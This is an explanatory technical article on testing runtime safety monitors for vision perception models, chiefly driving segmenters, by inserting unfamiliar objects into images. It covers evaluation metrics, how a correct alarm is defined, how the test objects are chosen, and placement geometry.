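# Inserting synthetic unfamiliar objects into images to test vision safety monitors

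## What a vision safety monitor does and why tests insert objects

A vision safety monitor is software that watches a perception model while it runs and raises an alarm when the model's output is unsafe to rely on. Perception models turn camera images into a description of the surroundings, and self-driving cars, drones and surgical robots act on that description. One way to test a monitor is to take an ordinary image, insert a kind of object that was absent from the perception model's training data, and check whether the alarm goes off. Most published work on such tests concerns road driving.

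Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, ran a segmenter, a model that assigns a class to every pixel of an image, on a street scene containing a tiger. The segmenter had been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images from European cities, and it labelled the tiger "person" with high confidence. It was working as designed. Most segmenters trained on Cityscapes choose among 19 classes, such as road, car and person, with no option for "none of these". The last step, called softmax, rescales the raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one, however badly every class fits. "Person" therefore gets a high probability if it scores well above the other 18 classes, even when it fits the tiger badly.

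A car whose software mistakes a tiger for a person can still brake for it. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) gives a worse case, in which the model classifies a wild animal as "road".

### Where a monitor can look

Safety monitors are older than machine learning. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mobile robot that must not collide with people. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. An engineer can write down and check that rule, but nobody can write a comparable one for raw pixels, so developers mostly fit vision monitors to data. A vision monitor can examine the perception model's input image, its activations (the intermediate numbers inside the model), or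 its output.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that uses only the input image. A vision foundation model, which is a large image model trained on broad data for general use, converts each Cityscapes training image into a vector. In the version that performed best, the vector has 768 numbers. A second, smaller model estimates how densely the training vectors fill each region of the vector space. If a new image's vector lands in a sparse region, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor doesn't need access to the segmenter, which helps when the segmenter is a supplier's closed product. However, it produces only one density estimate per image, so it can't locate a sofa on the road, and it has no information about whether this particular segmenter would have handled the image correctly.

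Monitors of internal activations are tied more closely to the model. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, monitor an object detector, a model that draws a rectangle around each object and names its class. For every detection on the training images, they record a vector of 1,024 activations from a layer near the output. They group the vectors of each class into clusters, and the lowest and highest values in each dimension of a cluster define a box in 1,024-dimensional space. One class may need many boxes because its vectors may not form a single cluster. They then widen the boxes until 95% of the detections of familiar objects fall inside. At runtime, the monitor rejects any detection labelled "pedestrian" whose vector lies outside all the pedestrian boxes. On one driving dataset, the check added 0.3 milliseconds to a computation of about 41 milliseconds. Because the monitor only checks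 detections, it cannot catch a sofa that the detector misses entirely. *TRIM* (2026) applies activation statistics to detectors that work in three dimensions.

The simplest output monitor takes the highest class probability at each pixel and treats a low value as a warning sign. It takes little compute, but it misses the tiger because the highest probability there was large. A later method, RbA, treats a region as an outlier when the model rejects it for every known class, according to *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026). *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes an output monitor that compares the object lists of several perception models within a safety zone and raises a flag when the lists differ by more than a set tolerance.

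Ferreira and colleagues note that most studies stop once the monitor raises an alarm, and that the usual default reactions are to hand control back to a human driver or to brake hard. Handing back control can be dangerous when the driver has no time to react, and braking hard can be dangerous on a motorway. False alarms therefore create risks of their own, which a test misses if it counts only the unfamiliar objects the monitor detects.

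### What counts as unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution (OOD) object belongs to a class that is absent from the training classes of the monitored model, which is the perception model whose outputs the monitor checks. A known object belongs to one of those training classes. Both terms depend on the model, so a sofa is an OOD object for a segmenter trained on Cityscapes but a known object for one trained on living rooms. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same criterion in its benchmark, under which a car in a novel colour is not an OOD object. Applying the criterion incorrectly makes a test's scores misleading. For example, Lost and Found, a dataset of real road hazards, counts children as anomalies even though people appear in the Cityscapes training data, so a monitor that correctly treats a child as familiar gets a lower score.

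Domain shift is a change in weather, place, camera or rendering that leaves the object classes the same. A snowy street with only cars and pedestrians on it contains no OOD object, however strange it looks next to the training images. Much of the literature calls this covariate shift; Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, contrast it with semantic shift, which includes new classes of object. The bare phrase "out-of-distribution" often covers both, and a good score for "OOD detection" may turn out to be a good score for detecting fog. The monitor of Keser and colleagues responds to fog and to strange objects alike, by design. If it flags a foggy photograph of a sofa on a road, the alarm alone does not reveal which of the two set it off. (A segmenter can also be wrong about a perfectly familiar scene; an input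 on which it is wrong, familiar or not, is an out-of-model-scope error.)

### From score to alarm

Most monitors first compute an anomaly score, a number for each pixel, object or image that is higher for less familiar input. Pixel scores are often displayed as a heatmap over the photograph, with red for high and blue for low, as *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does. To turn the scores into an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold, and the monitor flags every pixel whose score exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more of an unfamiliar object but also flags more of the harmless street. Further rules may then apply. For example, in the general anomaly test of Chan and colleagues, the default procedure discards flagged patches smaller than 500 pixels, which removes specks but would also remove a small, distant object.

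In an invented example, an image has 1,000 pixels, of which 20 show a sofa and 980 show the normal street. The 20 sofa pixels are the mask, which is the correct answer for the test. The table shows the result at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Sofa pixels flagged | Normal pixels flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 16/65 = 25% | 16/20 = 80% | 49/980 = 5% |
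| Lower | 19 of 20 | 147 of 980 | 19/166 = 11% | 19/20 = 95% | 147/980 = 15% |

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to the sofa, recall is the share of sofa pixels that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal pixels that it flags. At the higher threshold, the false positive rate is only 5%, yet three out of four flagged pixels are wrong. This happens because normal pixels outnumber sofa pixels by 49 to one, so even 5% of them is a large number of pixels.

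Researchers usually want to compare scores without first choosing a threshold. Average precision (AP), which some papers call AuPRC, does this by moving the threshold through its whole range, plotting precision against recall, and taking the area under the curve. A perfect monitor has an AP of 100%, while random scores give roughly the share of OOD pixels in the test set, which is 2% for the invented image. In Blum and colleagues' 2019 results, the highest-probability monitor reached an AP of 12.9% on Fishyscapes Static, their set of street images with added objects, where random scores reached 2.5%. The best methods have since scored much higher. De Jorge and colleagues measured 95.1% on the same set for a monitor trained on inserted objects.

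Chance-level AP depends on the share of OOD pixels, so AP values from different test sets are not directly comparable. Chan and colleagues report an AP of 28.0% for the highest-probability monitor on one set of real photographs, where OOD pixels make up about 14% of the evaluated area, and 15.7% on another, where they make up about 0.3%. The monitor therefore scored roughly twice the chance level on the first set and fifty times the chance level on the second, despite its lower AP there.

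AUROC is the probability that a random OOD pixel scores higher than a random normal pixel. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It does not depend on how rare OOD pixels are. Doubling the amount of similar street in the invented image would leave AUROC unchanged but lower AP, since there would be twice as many false alarms for the same sofa. For this reason, Blum and colleagues reject measures like AUROC for pixel scores and rank methods by AP. AUROC is better suited to tests that score whole images and include plenty of both normal and OOD images. Keser and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 on photographs of real road hazards and 0.99 on Cityscapes images into which a generative model had drawn strange objects.

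FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the monitor flags when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of OOD pixels. In the table it is the 15% in the lower row. The highest-probability monitor had an FPR95 of 39.8% on Fishyscapes Static, so catching 95% of the added objects' pixels meant also flagging about two fifths of the normal pixels, too many for any vehicle to use. Some papers use the same name for a measure of misses rather than false alarms, though lower is still better. Keser and colleagues and Wu and colleagues treat normal inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. The 0.16 that Keser and colleagues report on real road hazards therefore means that 16% of the hazard images passed as normal.

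All pixel measures are biased towards large objects. A sofa close to the camera may cover a hundred times as many pixels as a box further down the road, so a monitor that finds the sofa but misses the box scores almost as well as one that finds both. Chan and colleagues therefore also count whole objects found and missed, which shows the weaknesses of the methods they tested more clearly.

### Why testers insert objects

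Photographs of real strange objects on real roads would be the natural test material, but few exist. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, observe that cameras seldom capture such objects unless someone has put them on the road on purpose. That is practical for a cardboard box in a quiet street, but not for a tiger or for a sofa in the fast lane, and de Jorge and colleagues call collecting such images inefficient and even hazardous. Labelling adds more work, because somebody has to mark each object pixel by pixel. Chan and colleagues had at least three people review every labelled image, and their two test sets contained 100 and 327 images. They write that their data is nowhere near enough to represent every possible type of anomaly.

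Photographs from the web are easier to get, but they come from other countries and other cameras. A low score on them may reflect this domain shift as much as the object, and de Jorge and colleagues warn that such sets can make a monitor look worse than it is. Insertion avoids much of this problem because the street and the camera can stay the same. The tester can also choose any object, and the editing process can supply the mask. If the tester starts with an existing image, they can compare the monitor's scores on the same scene with and without the object.

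Testers insert objects in three ways:

- Pasting copies the pixels of a photographed object into another photograph, as Blum and colleagues did for Fishyscapes Static.
- Rendering computes the picture of an object from a 3D model, often along with the whole street in a simulator, as in the StreetHazards dataset.
- Inpainting has a generative model redraw a chosen region of a real photograph, usually from a text prompt such as "a cat".

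Chan and colleagues called the synthetic images available in 2021 unrealistic and unrepresentative of what can happen on a road. Better image generators weaken this objection but don't eliminate it. An inserted tiger has edges, lighting and image noise that differ from the rest of the photograph, and a monitor that responds to those differences will pass the test but may still miss a real tiger. Blum and colleagues kept real photographs from Lost and Found in their benchmark partly to identify methods that detect the editing instead of the object.

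## Deciding what the monitor must flag

Before the test, the tester must decide whether the monitor should flag images outside the training distribution, the range of images that the training data represents, or images that the monitored model gets wrong. This choice is easy to overlook because a mattress pasted into a photograph of a street usually meets both conditions. But it determines whether the monitor is wrong to raise no alarm when the model misses a pedestrian on an ordinary street, and whether it is right to flag a mattress that the car would have avoided anyway.

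### Two definitions of a correct alarm

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define both rules formally. Let f be the monitored model, and let Ω be an oracle that returns the right answer for every input x. The model scope, D_f, is the set of inputs on which the model is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The ideal error monitor returns 0 (accept) for every input x in D_f and 1 (alarm) for every other input. Inputs outside D_f are out-of-model-scope errors. The ideal OOD monitor applies the same rule to D_ID, the set of inputs from the training distribution, instead of D_f.

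Nobody can build either monitor, but a tester can work out which images in a labelled test set each would flag. For the OOD monitor, the tester only needs to know which images contain an inserted object. For the error monitor, the tester has to run the model and compare its output with the labels, then repeat this after every retraining, because D_f changes with the model.

The weakness of the OOD rule is that D_ID has no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as cat and truck, in three steps. The model's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, but the definition doesn't determine at which step the images became OOD. Researchers also disagree about how to handle such images. According to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), some want models to cope with every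 domain shift and would reserve alarms for new classes, although a severe shift can hide the cues that the model needs. An advantage of testing with inserted objects is that new classes are much less ambiguous. For example, a mattress is outside the Cityscapes classes in any lighting.

The term "out-of-model-scope" also has more than one meaning. Dario and colleagues apply it to any monitor that reads the model's activations or outputs, including many that other papers call OOD detectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to inputs that fail to activate the internal features the model's prediction relies on.

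### Where the two rules disagree

The model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly. After the first brightening step, it still classified four in five images correctly, so a monitor that rejected all of them would mostly discard correct answers. The model may also get a familiar input wrong, for example by missing a pedestrian on a sunny street much like those in its training data. An ideal OOD monitor would not flag that input, so the error would reach the rest of the system.

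For novel classes in classification, only the second kind of disagreement remains. The model can only output its own classes, so f(x) can never equal Ω(x), and the model misclassifies every novel image.

The decision is less clear-cut in driving, where any Cityscapes label for a mattress is wrong, but some wrong labels, like "person" for the tiger, still lead to acceptable actions. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues point out that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change the vehicle's behaviour. They also describe an emergency braking system that stops for a pedestrian but only slows down slightly for a moving vehicle. A mattress labelled "car" may therefore be harmless if the software stops for any stationary obstacle in its lane, and dangerous if it predicts that the "car" will drive on. This means a driving system can handle some unfamiliar inputs safely, but the image alone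 doesn't show whether a given mattress is one of them, so the tester has to know what the vehicle does with each label.

The usual scoring for object detectors compares their boxes with labelled boxes for the known classes, and a mattress has no such box. If the detector ignores the mattress, the scoring therefore counts no error, and it counts a false alarm if the monitor flags the image, even if the car is about to hit the mattress. A tester who wants to use the error rule should label the mattress as an obstacle and count a miss as an error.

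### How many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch

Guérin and colleagues tested whether OOD detection is a good stand-in for error detection. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. They started from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each, they prepared nine OOD sets: three with novel classes, three with a domain shift (brightness, blur or pixelation) and three with adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to make a model fail. Pairing each of the 27 OOD sets with two network architectures gave 54 scenarios.

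On novel classes, the perfect OOD detector had a precision of 1 at finding errors, because the model is always wrong about a class it wasn't trained on. Its median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of these scenarios it missed more than 7% of the model's errors, all of them on familiar images. On domain shifts and attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors, and its precision fell because the model often classified the altered images correctly.

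The recall figure depends heavily on the proportion of novel images. If a model is wrong on 500 of 10,000 familiar images, and the test adds 10,000 novel images that all count as errors, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. With only 100 novel images, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%. Strange objects are rare on real roads, so the gap there is probably much wider than in these experiments.

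The choice of rule also changed which monitor looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six published monitors across the 54 scenarios. Outside-the-Box, a box monitor like that of Wu and colleagues, had the highest recall on errors but not on OOD images. A ranking by OOD scores is therefore a poor guide to which monitor will catch a model's errors.

All of this comes from classifiers of tiny images, where each image has one right answer. A segmenter gets at least a few pixels wrong in almost every street scene, so anyone who applies the error rule to driving must also decide what size and location of error warrant an alarm.

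Later work has taken up the error rule. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the images come from. *Trust Your Generator* (2024) links the rule to SOTIF, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking. The paper's test set includes images the classifier got wrong and familiar images altered until the classifier failed on them. *OODBench* (2026) describes a general shift in OOD research from detecting new classes to detecting failures.

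### The 79-dataset benchmark

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) is older but reports the most negative result on such monitors. It tested three of them on 79 datasets and concluded that they were no more accurate than a random monitor. The first tried to reconstruct the input image and raised an alarm if the result differed too much from the original. The second, Outside-the-Box, checked activations, and the third, ODIN, used rescaled output probabilities. The monitored model was a small classifier with about 100,000 parameters, trained on German traffic signs or on CIFAR-10.

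The datasets covered novel classes, noise, severe sensor failures, domain shifts such as snow and fog, and adversarial attacks. Only three of the 79 contained novel classes, and the novel examples were whole images from another collection, such as Belgian traffic signs among German ones. None had an unfamiliar object inserted into an otherwise normal scene.

The benchmark's main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for random alarms and −1 for one that is always wrong. On novel classes, the three monitors scored between 0.01 and 0.23. They caught many novel images but also flagged at least half of the familiar ones. They made the overall system worse on familiar German signs, where the classifier scored 0.96 alone but between 0.50 and 0.64 when a monitor could cancel its answers. Some results were better, such as the reconstruction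 monitor's score of 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow.

The thresholds may explain part of the failure. The benchmark's thresholds came from familiar data alone, which is realistic, since nobody knows in advance what will appear on the road. But ODIN divides the class scores by 1,000 before the softmax step, which pushes the highest of 43 probabilities close to 1/43, or 0.0233. The threshold was 0.0237, so a tiny change to it could have reversed a large share of the decisions. Ferreira and colleagues warn that other threshold criteria would give different results.

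Newer monitors do better, though how much depends on the test. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a hard test in which monitors must pick out novel classes when all the normal images have undergone a domain shift. ODIN reaches an AUROC of 58%, little better than guessing, and the paper's own method reaches 80%. Keser and colleagues' monitor also did far better than chance on photographs of real road hazards. The 2021 conclusion is best read as a warning about three early monitors and their thresholds, and it doesn't establish how a current monitor would respond to a mattress.

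### Comparing the system with and without its monitor

A detection score doesn't reveal whether the vehicle is better off with the monitor. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for that. In their simplest form, each is a share of all test images:

- Safety gain is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm.
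- Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor stays silent.
- Availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor raises an alarm anyway.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. In the general form, the tester gives every outcome a safety score and a mission score. Safety gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it. Residual hazard is the average safety score of a perfect model minus that of the monitored system. Availability cost is the average mission score lost by adding the monitor. Graded scores let the tester treat a stop sign read as "speed limit 30" as worse than a 30 sign read as "speed limit 20". They also allow safety gain to be negative, which can happen when a monitor rejects a good spot for an emergency drone landing and only worse ones remain.

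In a hypothetical test, the tester inserts a mattress into 100 street images and leaves another 100 unchanged. The segmenter labels the mattress "road" in 60 images and "car" in 40, and this vehicle would brake safely for anything labeled "car". In 5 of the unchanged images, the segmenter misses a pedestrian. The monitor raises an alarm on 50 of the 60 "road" images, 30 of the 40 "car" images, 1 of the 5 images with a missed pedestrian, and 9 of the other 95 unchanged images.

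| An alarm is correct if | Images that need one | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the image contains an OOD object | 100 | 80/200 = 0.40 | 20/200 = 0.10 | 10/200 = 0.05 |
| the model mislabels the mattress or misses a pedestrian | 105 | 81/200 = 0.405 | 24/200 = 0.12 | 9/200 = 0.045 |
| the model's error would make the vehicle act unsafely | 65 | 51/200 = 0.255 | 14/200 = 0.07 | 39/200 = 0.195 |

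The monitor raised the same 90 alarms in every row. Its availability cost is about four times higher in the last row than in the others because the 30 alarms for "car" mattresses count as needless there. Under the OOD rule, the residual hazard does not include the four pedestrians that both the segmenter and the monitor missed.

Even the last row scores each image on its own, but in a vehicle an alarm affects what happens next. Guerin and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which a simulated car braked for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. Scored image by image, the monitor caught about three quarters of the pedestrian detector's errors, at an availability cost of 0.065. Scored by accidents, it prevented only half, at an availability cost of 0.80. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one early false alarm was enough to keep it from finishing.

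*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applied the three measures to real road photographs. Its monitors predicted an object detector's misses from conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. Two standard classifiers used as monitors had safety gains of 0.18 and 0.19, about the same as the 0.20 for random alarms. Small differences in these results mean little, because safety gain plus residual hazard should be identical for all monitors of one detector on the same images, and here the sum ranges from 0.40 to 0.47.

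When only misses of a stopped car in the vehicle's path are counted, a neural network monitor removed most of the hazard, but its availability cost was 0.77. The monitor that Salvi and colleagues propose had an availability cost of only 0.03, but its safety gain was zero. A monitor can easily achieve a low availability cost if it rarely raises an alarm.

### Why keep the OOD rule as well

Even if errors are what matter, one reason to keep the OOD rule is that a harmless outcome on an unfamiliar object may be luck. The segmenter that labels a mattress "car" in one image may label it "road" a few metres further on, and nothing in its training gives reason to expect otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes the general point that once the distribution shifts, developers can no longer rely on the assumptions behind their model. A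 cautious safety case may therefore require an alarm for the mattress whatever label it received.

Coverage is another reason, since a test set of ordinary street images, scored by errors alone, may contain no strange objects. Ferreira and colleagues argue in their survey that testers should include every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may catch errors from one source and miss those from another. Although Guérin and colleagues criticize the OOD rule, they also recommend putting OOD samples into error tests and note that few such tests include them.

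Dario and colleagues provide some experimental support from tests on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model was wrong on 20% of 2,212 test images. An OOD monitor that checked simple image properties such as brightness had a safety gain of 0.041, and a box monitor on the model's activations had a gain of 0.040. Combining the monitors raised the gain to 0.071, so they mostly caught different errors, but the availability cost rose to 0.20. Under heavy artificial noise, the model failed on 82% of images. The OOD monitor caught every failure, while the box monitor's safety gain was only 0.047.

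The OOD monitor rejected every noisy image, including the 18% that the model got right, so that contrast is less impressive than it looks. The corruptions were also domain shifts of the kind that a brightness check detects. A mattress on the runway would barely change an image's overall brightness, so the experiment supports using both kinds of monitor but doesn't show that either would catch an inserted object.

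Scoring a monitor by the OOD rule also exposes a weakness that error scores can hide. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many OOD detectors measure the model's uncertainty, or how far its features lie from familiar ones, and that neither is the same as being OOD. Such a monitor may do well on errors in ordinary traffic, where a distant, blurred pedestrian makes the model uncertain, but miss an object that the model labels confidently, such as the tiger.

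In a test with inserted objects, using both rules takes little extra work. For each edited image, the tester records in one column whether it contains an OOD object and in another whether the model's output would lead the vehicle to act unsafely, then scores the same alarms against each column. An alarm for a mattress labelled "car" is correct by the first column and needless by the second, and readers can judge how much it should count. When the developers retrain the model on the same classes, the tester has to redo only the second column.

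## Choosing the objects and where to place them

A column that records whether each image contains an OOD object is only as good as the list of objects it is based on. Published lists contain between 12 and 93 kinds of object, and the choice of objects depends partly on the insertion method.

Blum and colleagues pasted objects from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined objects of 20 classes. They used 12 classes that Cityscapes lacks: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and television. Loiseau and colleagues drew their objects with a generative model, so they could choose any object. Their only stated condition was that the object not belong to a Cityscapes class, and their 42 objects include a bathtub, an arcade machine, a dolphin and 15 other animals.

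de Jorge and colleagues chose 25 objects that might plausibly turn up on a city street. About half are clutter, such as a wheelie bin, a suitcase or a dumped mattress, and the rest are animals, from cats and dogs to a llama and a skunk. The list has both a crocodile and an alligator, and "furniture" as well as a chair and a sofa, so it covers fewer than 25 really different things.

*ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the longest list of objects, with 93 types generated in six kinds of scene and six kinds of weather for broad coverage. Its test set has 1,200 images, or about 13 per type if each image contains one object. That is enough for an overall score but too few to judge how well a monitor handles a single type, such as horses.

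A dataset with many images can also contain few distinct objects. *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of Lost and Found with 1,043 images and 1,709 obstacle appearances, but only seven different objects. Developers may also tune their monitors to any fixed public list of objects, so Blum and colleagues planned a further test set with new objects from the web every three months.

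### What a dolphin on the road tests

Mattresses fall off vehicles, so a monitor that misses one has missed a hazard that safety analysts can list. A dolphin represents the hazards nobody thought to list. A monitor that misses the dolphin has a serious problem, but one that detects it may still miss a grey mattress lying flat on grey asphalt.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) sorted photographs of unfamiliar objects by how close the objects were to an object detector's training classes. For detectors trained on Pascal VOC, the near group included foxes, zebras and beds, which resemble the dogs, horses and sofas in the training data. The detectors located near objects more easily than far ones but mistook them for known classes more often, so a stranger object is not always easier for a detector to handle.

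A detector may therefore fail to detect the dolphin, which leaves a monitor that only checks detections with nothing to check. The usual scores can leave out these failures. In an older benchmark that Montoya and colleagues examined, one detector trained on driving images returned no detections in 59% of the images in one OOD set, and the published AUROC and FPR95 values excluded those images.

A list for a Cityscapes segmenter should therefore include some near objects, such as a gorilla (near "person"), as well as far ones. Montoya and colleagues measured distance with CLIP, a vision foundation model that gives similar images similar vectors. They compared whole photographs, so their distances reflect the scenery as well as the object. A tester who inserts objects could instead compare a crop of each object with crops of the known classes.

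Dolphins have another drawback if a generative model draws them. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, report that stronger inpainting models tend to favour objects that suit the scene and are worse at producing ones that don't, so a high anomaly score may reflect a badly drawn dolphin. Reporting results for plausible and implausible objects separately is safer, because a good average could come mostly from the dolphins.

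### Checking that an object is unfamiliar

The names of the training classes alone don't show whether an object is unfamiliar, because annotators follow written definitions. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) includes its definitions, and several objects on the published lists may not count as unfamiliar under them. In the table, "dynamic" and "static" are catch-all labels for movable and fixed things that fit no other class, and neither is among the 19 classes that segmenters learn.

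| Listed object | Cityscapes definition | Status for a Cityscapes segmenter |
|---|---|---|
| Baby | "Person" includes babies | Known object |
| Cement mixer | "Truck" includes lorries with a body separate from the cab | Known if the picture shows a lorry, OOD if it shows a small drum mixer |
| Wheelie bin, suitcase, stroller, dog, chair | Movable bins, luggage, buggies, animals and chairs are "dynamic" | OOD, but may appear in training images |
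| Billboard | Permanently mounted commercial signs are "static" | OOD, but may appear in training images |

The baby should come off the list, for the same reason that children don't belong among the anomalies in Lost and Found. The bins and billboards are harder to judge. Cordts and colleagues ignored pixels with catch-all labels when training their segmenters, so those segmenters never learned a class for bins. But a monitor trained on the images themselves, such as the density monitor of Keser and colleagues, has learned to treat streets with bins as normal, so a bin is a harder test for it. A bin is an easier test for two monitors that Blum and colleagues evaluated, because those monitors used the catch-all regions of Cityscapes as training examples of the unfamiliar.

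The catch-all labels don't identify specific objects, so someone has to look at those regions to find out whether they contain, say, a mattress. Montoya and colleagues cleared their OOD images of known objects in two stages. A program removed images with overlapping labels, and then people inspected the rest for unlabelled objects. They had found unlabelled people and parts of people, as well as dining tables on which annotators had marked only the cutlery, glasses and food.

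Such leftovers also distort scores. *In or Out?* (2023) shows that OOD detectors are often penalised for recognising them correctly. Tests with inserted objects have the reverse problem, because the original street image may already contain an unfamiliar object, such as a wheelie bin. If the monitor flags the bin, the test counts a false alarm, because the mask covers only the inserted object. Blum and colleagues avoid this by excluding the original image's catch-all pixels from the score.

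The more classes a model is trained on, the harder it is to find objects that clearly fall outside them. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) describes a benchmark with 150 known categories. The benchmark includes only real photographs in which every object is clearly known or clearly unfamiliar, which limited it to 111 images.

An object that never appears in the segmenter's training images may still have appeared in the images used to train its backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. Most segmenters start from a backbone already trained on other images. All the segmenters in Cordts and colleagues' comparison started from backbones trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include the tiger. Newer backbones such as DINOv2 are trained on very large collections of unlabeled web images, so there is no class list to check.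 It is hard to think of an everyday object that would be missing from those collections.

The tiger still counts as an OOD object, but a good score may depend on features the backbone learned from tigers. The result may not carry over to an object that is also rare on the web, such as a torn piece of machinery. A tester can't remove this dependence but can report which backbone the model used.

The monitor's own training data needs the same check. Many recent monitors use outlier exposure, which means they are trained on examples of unfamiliar objects to give such objects high scores. The examples usually come from COCO, a photograph collection with 80 labelled classes. These include all 12 classes in Fishyscapes Static, so every kind of object in that test is already familiar to a monitor trained this way.

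Experiments by de Jorge and colleagues suggest that the training objects need not come from exactly the same classes as the test objects. They trained monitors on either the 25 classes in their test or COCO classes. On their edited Cityscapes images, one monitor reached an AP of 95.8% with the matching classes and 94.7% with the COCO classes, while another reached 93.2% and 94.3% respectively. But all the training objects came from the generator that made the test, so these figures don't show how the monitors would do on objects inserted in another way.

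### Random positions or the road

Blum and colleagues placed their objects almost at random, so that every pixel had a comparable chance of being anomalous. Their only constraints were to keep objects off the visible part of the recording car, and to make mammals more likely in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes more likely in the upper half. Random placement prevents a monitor from performing well just by giving high anomaly scores to the middle of the road, but it also produces scenes that could not happen, such as a sofa halfway up a building.

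For their test sets, de Jorge and colleagues restricted every object except birds to the road. They located "the road" with an open-vocabulary segmenter, which finds whatever region a text prompt names, and then chose a region of random size within it. They also showed people pairs of images, one with the object placed this way and one with it placed at random, and asked which looked more realistic. People preferred the guided placement in 43% of cases and the random one in 18%, and in 39% the preference was unclear.

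The unclear share is unsurprising because road fills much of a Cityscapes image, so random placement often puts the object on the road too. The generator also drew a different object at each position, so people were comparing the objects as well as their positions. The study supports using guided placement to make images more believable, but it did not measure whether monitors score the two kinds of image differently.

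### How large the object should appear

Putting an object on the road doesn't give it the right size. A few lines of geometry do, if the road is flat and the camera looks straight ahead. Let H be the camera's height above the road, z the distance to the object, and f the focal length in pixels, which sets how large things appear. The point where the object touches the road lies n rows of pixels below the horizon:

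n = f × H / z

An object of height h at the same distance covers p rows:

p = f × h / z

Dividing the second equation by the first removes both the focal length and the distance:

p = n × h / H

An object's height in pixels should be the number of rows between the horizon and the object's base, times the object's real height divided by the camera's height above the road. If an object 0.6 m tall touches the road 200 rows below the horizon, and the camera is 1.5 m above the road, the object should be 200 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 80 pixels tall. As a quick check, an object as tall as the camera is high reaches the horizon wherever it stands.

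The rule also follows from the map that Lis and colleagues compute, which gives the width in pixels of a one-metre object at every point on the road. Their version accounts for camera tilt by multiplying the result by the cosine of the tilt angle, which changes it by less than half a per cent at five degrees. The table uses their focal length for Cityscapes (2,265 pixels) and a camera height of 1.5 m.

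| Rows below the horizon | Distance | Height of a 0.6 m object |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 m | 80 pixels |
| 100 | 34 m | 40 pixels |
| 50 | 68 m | 20 pixels |

The table also shows a problem with drawing positions uniformly across the image. The 50 rows between the last two lines cover 34 m of road, while the 50 rows just below the first line cover less than 4 m. Most objects will therefore land close to the car, where there is little time to brake. Lis and colleagues instead laid a grid on the road, with points 3.5 m apart along it and 1 m across it, and shifted each point slightly at random.

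The size calculation is most sensitive to error for distant objects. If the tester puts the horizon 10 rows too high or too low, the size is off by 5% for an object 200 rows below the horizon, but by 20% for one 50 rows below it. For photographs without camera data, Lis and colleagues assumed a camera height of 1.5 m and put the horizon 16 pixels above the top edge of the visible road, which they call a very rough estimate. The rule fails on hills because the road no longer lies in one plane.

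Published sets don't always pass this check. Loiseau and colleagues drew objects in square boxes between a quarter and half as tall as the image, anywhere in its bottom three quarters. A Cityscapes image is 1,024 pixels tall, so the smallest box is 256 pixels tall. If the camera is 1.5 m above the ground, a penguin that fills this box with its feet 200 pixels below the horizon would be 1.9 m tall.

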